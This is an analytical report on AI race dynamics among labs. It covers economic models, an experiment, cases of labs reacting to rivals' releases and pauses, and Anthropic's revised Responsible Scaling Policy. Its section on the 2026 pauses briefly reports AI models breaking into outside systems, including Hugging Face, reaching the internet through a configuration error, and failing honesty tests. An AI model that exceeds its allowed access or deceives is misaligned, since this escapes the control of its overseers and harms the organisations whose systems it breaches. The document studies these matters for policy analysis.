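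Labs race in this model because they compete for a prize and because each ignores most of the harm it might cause. The two causes multiply, so it is hard to say how much of the risk comes from each. With no reward for arriving early, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. If each lab counted all the hazard from its own research but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall to 33%. Removing the competition after that would close the remaining 39% of the gap. Competition's share of the gap is therefore 91% if it is removed first and 39% if it is removed second, and someone could quote either figure to support their preferred explanation.

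### One lab slowing down alone

Suppose one of the three labs commits to a lower research share and the other two then do whatever suits them best. Gan compares the result with a rule that holds all three to the same share:

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk with one lab restrained | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
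| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In the first row, the lab almost stops capability research. Its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35% of compute, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, a change of −180,000 microdooms. This is about 27% of the reduction that a common rule at the same share would achieve. Milder restraint gives up much less speed and still achieves 28–30% of the reduction from the matching common rule.

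About 14 of those 18 points come from the lab's own systems, and only about 4 come from the rivals' competitive response. In Gan's model, the industry's hazard is the average of the three labs' hazards. The restrained lab's own hazard almost disappears, so the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if the rivals had stayed at 50%.

When one lab drops back, each of the other two has nearly a half chance of winning instead of a third. The contest between them is closer, so a month's head start changes each lab's chances more, which gives both a reason to speed up. But each lab also expects to be richer, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe and more reason to be cautious. In the first row, the second effect is larger, though it could easily have been smaller, so the rivals slow down and their hurdle falls from 8.3% to roughly 7.5% a month.

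If one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down only if Π/B, the prize relative to the value of each lab's business, is greater than N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs. If the ratio is smaller, they speed up. With three labs the threshold is 3, the ratio Gan assumes, so a slight slowdown by one lab would not affect the others. With four labs the threshold is 8. A critic who says rivals would speed up and a supporter who says they would slow down may therefore simply disagree about the size of the prize.

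A promise by all three labs to slow down together would not hold unless someone enforced it. At the slow common pace, one more month of delay reduces the hazard by only 0.25%. A racing lab would need a reduction of 8.3% to find that delay worthwhile, so each lab would gain by speeding up again. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, doesn't limit speed, and in Gan's model it leaves the race as fast as before.

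### Adding a lab

An extra lab makes every lab race harder. Each lab bears a smaller fraction of the total hazard, so it ignores more of the harm it causes, and it has one more rival from which to take the prize. If the prize stays at three times the value of each business, Gan's formula gives:

| Labs | Hurdle a month | Research share | Length of takeoff | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
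| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Five labs give the same result as four, because the 5% for safety leaves each lab at most 95% of its compute for capability research.

Going from two labs to three adds 22 percentage points to the risk, more than one of three labs can remove by almost stopping its research. Someone who thinks OpenAI or Anthropic made the world more dangerous merely by existing could cite this result. The result assumes that nobody else would have taken the new lab's place, and that the new lab races for the prize as the old ones do.

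It also leaves out the danger from the new lab's own systems. Gan assumes that three labs working at a given pace are together exactly as dangerous as two labs working at that pace. This assumption isolates the effect on everyone's incentives, but Gan warns that the results don't measure what adding a real lab would do. When Gan instead gives each lab a fixed amount of hazard, a new lab adds danger directly but no longer lets the others ignore more of the danger they create. Each lab may then do less research as the number of labs grows, but in Gan's calculations for one to five labs, the total risk still rises with each added lab.

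### Publishing every finding

In Gan's model, if every lab published all its capability research as soon as it was done, the labs would slow to the same pace as under a common rule, though one might expect publication to speed up the race.

First, no lab can get ahead, because every discovery reaches its rivals immediately. Each lab has the same chance of winning the prize whatever it does, so it has no competitive reason to hurry. Second, each discovery moves all the labs forward together. A lab that adds to the shared knowledge brings its own profits closer and raises the hazard for the whole industry in the same proportion. It therefore compares the full hazard with the discount rate, as the labs do under a common rule, and its hurdle is 0.25% a month.

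This differs from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that more information makes a race more dangerous, because teams in their model learn how strong their rivals are without becoming stronger themselves, while publication in Gan's model gives everyone the same capability. Announcing an impressive test score while keeping the methods secret is closer to the earlier model, and could make rivals hurry.

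Real publication also falls well short of Gan's ideal. A lab that published three months late would still have a three-month head start, which at κ = 0.075 improves its odds against each rival by about 25%. Labs could keep their best research private. Published findings also reach foreign competitors, which Gan leaves out. And the result depends on all the labs publishing, so it doesn't show what happens if only one lab does.

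### Where Gan's numbers come from

The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios and forecasts, and is not a finding of the model. The 18 months, the assumption of three companies and the 40% risk under a strict safety regime come from the same example. Gan describes the numbers as an illustrative scenario, not estimates of anyone's actual risk.

The model also doesn't predict how fast labs race. Gan assumed that racing labs put 50% of their compute into research, then chose κ to make that their best choice. The 8.3% hurdle is therefore the value needed for labs to race that fast, and nobody has measured it. If the market rewards arriving early half as much, racing labs put only 8% of their compute into research and the risk is 49%. If it rewards arriving early twice as much, they put in 95% and the risk is 81%.

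Gan also repeats the calculation with a risk of 25% at full speed. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, gave that probability in 2022 for misaligned AI taking over by 2100. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. A common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, so it removes 21 percentage points instead of 69.

Gan's calibration fails if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%. Delay is then worth so little that labs would race faster than 50% even with no prize for arriving early, so no value of κ fits. Many of the AI researchers quoted earlier put the risk below that level, but their estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff.

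The calibration also fails if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, which makes each month of exposure more dangerous and delay less attractive. If κ stays at 0.075 and the takeoff at the usual research share would take nine months, labs race at the maximum of 95% and the risk is 77%. So people who expect AI to improve itself very quickly can't use the main results as they stand.

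Some of the simplifications give labs fewer choices than they really have. Labs set their research share once and keep it, so they can't react to a rival's lead. They earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, and all danger ends when it does. They also can't choose how much to spend on safety. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, labs respond by putting 75% of compute into research, and the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. Labs would also offset part of the benefit if one lab's discoveries made everyone's safety research more productive. If safety research were 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% if labs kept the same pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%.

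### Races that can stop themselves

The labs in Gan's model cannot agree to slow down, because none of them can watch what the others do and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment and sees how far the other has got. Safety, meaning the state of alignment research and the institutions that deal with AI, advances at a steady speed g. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

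The firms could race at full speed forever. They could also pace themselves, so that whoever is ahead waits for the other to catch up and both then advance only as fast as safety. Which of these is an equilibrium depends on λ, a single hazard rate that summarises how dangerous racing is:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
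- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The factor 1 − g is how much faster a racing firm moves than a pacing one. Multiplying it by α − β gives the extra profit growth when both firms race. If the danger is smaller than this extra growth, both firms do better by racing than by pacing, and no threat can stop them from racing. The upper limit uses α because a firm that slows down while its rival races gives up the full growth from its own capability.

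Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.9. The limits are 0.5 and 1, so both outcomes are possible. If the two firms start level, their formulas give each firm a payoff of 0.4 if both pace, compared with about 0.345 if both race. But if the rival keeps racing, a leader gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. So the leader does better by slowing down if it expects the rival to do the same, and by racing if it doesn't.

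In this middle range, one lab's restraint could change the risk by far more than Gan's 18 points or by almost nothing. If it convinces the rival that restraint will continue, both firms move from permanent racing to permanent safety. Otherwise, the lab gives up its lead for only a short period of safety. The outcome depends on what the rival expects, not on either firm's capabilities, so even complete knowledge of both firms' technology wouldn't be enough to calculate the change in risk.

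Better safety research helps more here than in Gan's model. With the same λ of 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the limits to 0.4 and 0.8, and racing stops being an equilibrium. Hiding capabilities has the opposite effect, because a firm that keeps its internal models secret until release can build a lead before its rival notices, and so has more to gain from breaking a shared pace. In part of the range, firms can keep a shared pace only if they release their models soon enough after building them. A lab that tells outsiders what its unreleased models can do may therefore make it easier for its rivals to hold back, although the same information would make them hurry in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The results differ because firms here move repeatedly and can reward each other for waiting, while teams in that model have only one chance to respond.

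### Racing when everyone expects to lose

Firms may also race when they think winning is worth less than nothing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between safety and being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, each one races even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda's explanation, reported by UChicago Harris (2026), is that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

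The three economists are more optimistic than Gan about the effect of a lab holding back. They find that if one firm credibly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too. They also find that a cautious public developer could make private ones more careful, so an additional competitor doesn't always make the race worse. Credible commitment is difficult for a private lab that calls itself cautious, because it faces the same rewards for speed as its rivals.

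Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows why a larger catastrophe might not deter anyone. Two players can deploy an AGI worth V (here a sum of money, unlike Gan's V) at a cost of I. It is safe with probability p and otherwise causes a loss D for each of them. If the leader takes the whole prize, the payoffs are:

> leader: pV − (1 − p)D − I
>
> follower: −(1 − p)D

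The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect that choice. A player prefers to lead whenever V is more than I/p. Leading has a positive expected payoff only when V is more than (I + (1 − p)D)/p. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

If p is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 1,000, a player prefers leading to following when the prize is above 12.5, but expects to gain from leading only when it is above 262.5. With a prize of 100, the leader expects to lose 130 and the follower 200, so both try to lead. Doubling D raises the upper limit to 512.5 and leaves the lower one at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which players race at an expected loss.

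The cancellation requires the follower to face exactly the same danger as the leader, which assumes complete replaceability, meaning that the rival deploys an equally dangerous system whatever the first player does. Suppose that in the example, holding back gives a 35% chance that nobody deploys. The expected loss from waiting then falls from 200 to 130, the same as from leading. If the chance is any higher, the player should wait, and a larger D makes waiting more attractive. The effect of fear of catastrophe on a lab's choice therefore depends on how likely its restraint is to prevent deployment.

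Tan also considers a lab that believes its own system would be safer than its rival's. This belief increases the lab's advantage from leading by D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. Tan calls this increase the "saviour premium". If the lab in the example thinks its rival's system has only a 0.7 chance of being safe, compared with 0.8 for its own, the premium is 100. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the lab would want to go first even if the prize were worth nothing. Such a lab becomes more eager to race as its fear of catastrophe grows. If it is right about its rival, its lead lowers the risk. But two labs can each believe that their own system is the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong.

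Tan proposes sharing the prize as one remedy. In the example, the follower would have to receive about 49% of it before neither player had a reason to deploy at an expected loss. Tan also proposes making the company that deploys liable for 2D, the combined loss to both players. A court could not collect after an extinction, so this would work only if the prospect of liability for lesser disasters deterred the company beforehand.

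*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about two countries that each choose to race or pause. It assumes that a winner who raced causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, while a winner who paused never does. A country with a large lead may therefore be able to pause, win anyway and remove the danger, which is impossible in Tan's model. If both countries think losing control would be bad enough compared with losing the race, pausing is in each country's own interest. In other cases, the country in front pauses and the one behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. When the two are nearly level and fear each other's victory more than a catastrophe, both race.

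## Whether rivals really speed up or slow down in response

Race models make different predictions about how rivals respond to a lab's actions. To choose between them, we can look at experiments where people play the role of AI companies, and at what real labs did after a competitor released an AI model or paused.

### A race between strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a game in which paired strangers each ran an imaginary technology company. The main analysis covers 338 of the 471 people recruited online, in 172 pairs.

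In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Players also earned money every round, in units worth two pence:

- If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit.
- If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2.
- If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6.

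The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 units, and players who tied split them. A winner, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

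With a maximum of 90%, two players who always chose Safe for nine rounds would expect 59 units each, and two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 7. Yet players in this group chose Unsafe 56% of the time after the first round, the same as with a maximum of 60%. With a maximum of 10%, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. They then searched the data for other patterns, so the patterns they found need to be tested in a new experiment.

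The clearest pattern was that players tended to follow their rival. In one analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 70%. A more detailed analysis gives a ratio of 1.9 for players who had themselves just chosen Safe. The researchers' preplanned analysis gives only 1.3, which would raise 50% to 57%, and falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Because that analysis allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, it may miss some of the influence that players had on each other early in the race and that lasted until the end.

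The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further behind seem to have been less likely to choose it again.

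The experiment gives some support to models such as Fudenberg and Koh's, in which each firm watches the other and responds. Players were more likely to choose Safe after a rival had done so, which suggests that caution can spread. But the experiment can't show how strongly companies respond, because a lab doesn't see exactly how carefully its rival tested a model, and a catastrophe would harm everyone, whereas a setback in the game harmed only the player who had it. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition adds to risk-taking. Fernández Domingos and Han add that each choice depended on the whole history of the race, so the association between rivals' choices doesn't measure the causal effect of a rival's last move.

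### ChatGPT and Google

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Four weeks earlier, Zoubin Ghahramani, a research executive at Google, had said in an interview that his company was holding back because it would not be responsible to let people mass-produce AI content without any controls, according to Fortune (2023).

Google's attitude changed within two months. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) interviewed six current and former Google and Meta employees, who described pressure to move faster. Google had issued a "code red" about launching AI products and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its approval process. In an internal presentation, Google said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it would take when releasing AI. Meta employees shared memos urging the company to speed up its own approvals.

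Google's schedule changed too. It had at first seemed in no hurry to release a chatbot, but BGR describes a later plan to have new AI products ready by its developer conference, usually held in May. The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google* cites a Bloomberg report that every major Google service with more than a billion users had to include generative AI within months.

This is the strongest evidence from these episodes that a release led a rival to cut back its safety review. It is much weaker evidence that ChatGPT sped up Google's research. According to CNBC, Google's "code red" project, Atlas, used LaMDA, a conversational model the company already had. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. We don't know when it would have done so without ChatGPT, so we can't say how many months ChatGPT brought the release forward.

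### DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that impressed people mainly because it was cheap for what it could do. About a week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman praised it on X and added "we will pull up some releases" (Business Standard, *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*, 2025).

Chief executives rarely admit so openly that a rival has changed their schedule, but Altman didn't say in the post which releases he meant or how far he would move them. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025), BGR guesses that he meant the o3 models, which OpenAI had already unveiled. Windows Central (2025) reports that Altman also planned to keep following OpenAI's research roadmap. If both are right, R1 brought forward the launch of models that were nearly finished and had little effect on the research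 behind later ones.

R1 may also have affected what OpenAI released. A few days later Altman said that OpenAI was on the wrong side of history and needed a different open-source strategy (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). By April the company was planning an open model. But Rao, a commentator, told Fortune (2025) that he didn't see this as a big reaction to DeepSeek, and that OpenAI stood to lose influence if it ignored open-source developers. Releasing an open model affects risk because the company can't recall downloaded copies if the model turns out to be dangerous, whereas it could withdraw a closed one.

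### Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2

The best-documented case of 2025–26 began when Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. In early December, OpenAI's Altman declared a "code red", three years after Google declared one (Goldman, 2025). The Standard reported that OpenAI paused projects outside its core business and moved teams to work on its models.

OpenAI had taken 97 days to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. It released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1. The week before, 9to5Mac had reported that the code red would bring the model out sooner than expected. OpenAI had reportedly planned to release it later in December. If so, it came out at most twenty days early.

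OpenAI denied that it was reacting to Google. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red helped with the release but wasn't the reason for its timing (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She said the company had spent many months building the model. Outside customers had already tested it for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a working version before Altman declared the code red.

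Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had a model that was almost ready and launched it a little early. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* reports that some employees asked for a later date so that they could improve the model. That suggests OpenAI gave up some improvements to launch sooner, but we can't tell from this whether it cut any safety tests. Simo said the company only releases models when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols.

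The code red also shifted staff and computing power towards ChatGPT, which could have mattered more than the launch date. The shift would speed up AI progress if it moved engineers from advertising to training better models, but could slow it down if it took researchers off long-term work to make a chatbot respond faster.

### The pauses of 2026

If labs speed up because their rivals do, they might also slow down when a rival does. In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work, which gives us a rough test of this.

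OpenAI acted first, with a two-week training pause after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the pause applied to models meant for release, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI still reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Its new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. Three days later, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

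OpenAI paused again on 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. This time it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not announce the resumption until 23 October. A rival that relied on OpenAI's announcements might have thought the pause lasted about a month.

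OpenAI also scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that it failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1 and two days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

Meanwhile the labs, including the two that had paused, kept releasing models:

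| Period in 2026 | OpenAI | Other labs |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | Releases GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta releases Muse Spark 1.3 |
| 20 September to 1 October | Pauses frontier training and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google announces Gemini 4 Argon |
| First half of October | Resumes training and rolls out a new ChatGPT interface | Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 5.5, Google opens Gemini 4 Argon to the public and Meta releases Muse Wonder |
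| By 17 November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2 and Google has released Gemini 4 Carbon |

The CODEW's *Four AI Models in 72 Hours* (2026) reports that the early September launches all came within 72 hours. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* contrasts the October launches with the previous month, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. PYMNTS's *Meta Raises Its AI Game as Google Opens Gemini 4 Argon* covers the launches by Google and Meta.

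OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released 44 models from the start of the year to 18 November, 12 of them in the six weeks from 7 October, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an Indian newspaper report. The three companies other than OpenAI released 21 models in the forty weeks before 7 October and 9 in the six weeks after, so their pace rose from about one model every two weeks to about three every two weeks.

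The count doesn't establish that the companies were exploiting OpenAI's pause. It treats a small, cheap model the same as a flagship, and the companies had probably begun work on most of these models before OpenAI stopped training. Google had another reason to hurry. In September it released only its lighter Flash models while OpenAI and Anthropic launched flagships, and TechRadar's *'Here's another few Flash models'* describes Gemini users growing impatient.

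At least one other company, Meta, delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Mark Zuckerberg revealed the delay, which affected a Muse model, in mid-September, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, so Meta seems to have been responding to its own model rather than to OpenAI's pause.

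OpenAI lost ground in the meantime. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 at release on an index of model ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. The previous Astra scored about 57, so until then OpenAI's best public model had trailed both. A lab that worries about losing its lead by pausing could cite this, although we don't know how GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored or how much of the gap the pauses caused. OpenAI also cut Astra's main prices by 20%, which is a way to compete without spending less time on safety tests.

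### Why the timing doesn't reveal the cause

If one lab acts and another follows, the first may have caused the second's decision, but the same event may also have influenced both. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work in the summer of 2026, shortly after each discovered that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Either might have paused even if the other had carried on. Labs also buy similar chips and try similar research ideas, so they can improve at about the same time without copying each other. Google credited better pretraining for part of the progress in Gemini 3, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-5.2, but OpenAI could hardly have redone its pretraining in the few weeks between the releases.

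Companies choose a model's launch date long after they start building it, so a rival's announcement can change the date much more easily than the model. Someone who looks only at launch dates will overestimate how much labs affect each other's research. They may also miss slower effects, such as a larger budget for a model that comes out a year later.

Researchers can't compare twenty companies that saw Gemini 3 with twenty that didn't, because there are very few labs and each release has its own circumstances. People also remember the releases that rivals reacted to and forget the ones that nobody answered, so averaging the famous cases would exaggerate the usual response.

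Public statements don't settle the matter, because the speakers had reasons to make them even if they weren't true. Altman had a reason to promise faster releases in January 2025, when investors were asking whether DeepSeek had caught up. Simo had a reason to deny any rush in December, when OpenAI was facing lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT's users. Employees who speak anonymously to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues.

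A release plan that a lab wrote before its rival's announcement would be much better evidence, because we could compare it with what the lab did, especially if it listed the tests due before launch. For GPT-5.2 we have only a press report of the original release date, and for Google in 2022 we have no such report.

### From days to microdooms

A change in a rival's schedule is only the first part of an estimate. We also need to know how much of the change the release caused, how much of it carries over to systems that could cause a catastrophe, and how much each month matters:

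> shift from the rival's response = d × c × k × v

Here d is how many months the rival moved its schedule forward, and c is the fraction of that speed-up the first lab caused. The carry-over, k, is the fraction of the speed-up that also brings forward the rival's most dangerous systems, and v is the increase in risk when those systems arrive a month sooner.

For GPT-5.2, d is at most twenty days, or about 0.66 months. We can take v from Gan's scenario, in which one of three labs arriving a month sooner raises the risk by about 0.7 percentage points. If, for illustration, Gemini 3 caused half of the move and a tenth of that half carries over, the shift in risk is 0.66 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.7, or about 0.023 percentage points (230 microdooms).

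The result depends heavily on k, the term we know least about. If the whole change carries over, the shift is 2,300 microdooms. If OpenAI launched a finished model early but built the next one on its original schedule, the shift is zero. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, GPT-5.4 in March and GPT-5.5 in April. This rapid pace would fit a high k, but OpenAI might have kept it up without the code red. The value of v is no more certain, because it comes from Gan's illustrative scenario.

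The effect of less testing needs to be calculated separately from the effect of an earlier launch, because either can happen without the other. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a flaw that would lead to catastrophe, or 100 microdooms. If full testing would catch 80% of such flaws and hurried testing catches 70%, the remaining risk rises from 20 microdooms to 30. These numbers are invented. For Google in 2023, though, less testing could matter more than the launch date, since the reports describe faster approvals and a greater willingness to take risks.

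The same method works for a pause, with the signs reversed. Suppose OpenAI's 11-day pause delayed its most dangerous future systems by the full 11 days, and two rivals each sped up by three days in response. In Gan's model each lab produces an equal share of the danger, so the net effect is the same as one lab waiting five days. At 0.7 percentage points a month, the risk falls by about 1,150 microdooms, compared with about 2,500 if the rivals hadn't reacted. If each rival had sped up by more than five and a half days, the pause would have raised the risk. We can't tell from that autumn's launches whether Google and Anthropic sped up by six days, by three or not at all.

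## Effects on safety norms, laws and political will

One lab's actions can change how carefully its rivals work and what governments require of all of them. Rivals may copy a safety practice that seems to work. Regulators may write the practice into law, which then binds companies that would never have copied it. But a lab that breaks or drops a promise lowers what people expect of labs, and the next lab to do the same can point to the precedent.

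These effects can be larger than those of the lab's own models. Suppose three labs each contribute 3 percentage points to a total risk of 9%, and a new practice removes a twentieth of a lab's contribution. The lab that invents it lowers the risk by 0.15 percentage points, or 1,500 microdooms. If both rivals copy it, the total reduction is 4,500 microdooms. But if they would have adopted the practice a year later anyway, the first lab can take credit for only that year of their improvement.

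Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this kind of copying a "race to the top", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) describes one way it happens. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false impression.

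Amodei also acknowledges that although a lab has more influence over its rivals' practices if it is ahead of them, being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the influence isn't worth the speedup, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

### From one company's policy to state law

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. It consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate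 safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic wanted others to copy the approach, and on its page about the policy it describes good risk governance as "exportable".

The best evidence of an effect comes from inside the company. Holden Karnofsky helped invent such policies and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he credits the RSP with making Claude much harder to jailbreak (trick into breaking its rules) on chemical and biological weapons. He says researchers developed new filters largely because of pressure from the policy, which also influenced dozens of smaller decisions across the company. He has an interest in praising his own project, but he also writes that he isn't sure the result was worth the effort, which makes his account more believable.

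It is harder to show that Anthropic influenced its rivals. Anthropic (2026) writes that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The order of events fits this, but the companies also shared a source for the idea, which Karnofsky and the evaluation nonprofit METR developed in 2023 and pitched. OpenAI might therefore have adopted a framework even if Anthropic had not. Some companies later added bioweapons filters similar to Anthropic's, but they also faced the same danger from their own models.

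The link to legislation is better supported. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act all deal with frameworks that frontier developers write to assess and manage catastrophic risks. Legislators could have chosen licences or fixed technical limits instead, so the resemblance to the labs' existing frameworks is better evidence of influence than timing alone. GovAI describes those frameworks as a foundation for these laws, while Anthropic says, more modestly, that the frameworks helped to inform the laws. Both refer to the industry's frameworks in general, so Anthropic can claim only part of the credit.

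The laws also adopted only part of the original idea. Karnofsky observes that a requirement to have something like an RSP is a substantial part of the most promising regulation, but that no law has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause. In his experience, policymakers care a great deal about what is feasible without slowing the industry. They will more readily require practices that labs already follow than ones nobody has tried. A lab's conduct therefore influences them more than its promises about the distant future.

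A company can also satisfy such a law without changing much. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a document separate from its RSP to comply with SB 53. He worries that a lab could submit one framework for the law and use a different one for its real decisions.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until 24 February 2026, the RSP contained what its change log calls "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) then replaced this commitment with two lists. One sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do. The other recommends safeguards for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

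An appendix keeps some promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly nobody else is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
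- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay if it has to.
- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race where some competitor is careless, which is the situation that worries people most. It does promise to explain its decisions, and it must publish risk reports every three to six months. Karnofsky says that if Anthropic goes ahead with high-risk systems, a report has to cover how its precautions compare with its rivals' and what it did to encourage regulation.

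Anthropic justifies the change mainly by arguing that one lab's pause could make the world less safe. If others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gives three further reasons:

- Tests can't show clearly when a model has become dangerous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but a long laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high either.
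- The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little attention at the federal level.
- No company can meet the highest security standards alone. The research organisation RAND judged that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Karnofsky adds that the old pledge was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If staff had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have had to stop work, possibly for years, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think his colleagues made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. If he is right, a strict promise can raise the risk by making a lab less honest about what its models can do.

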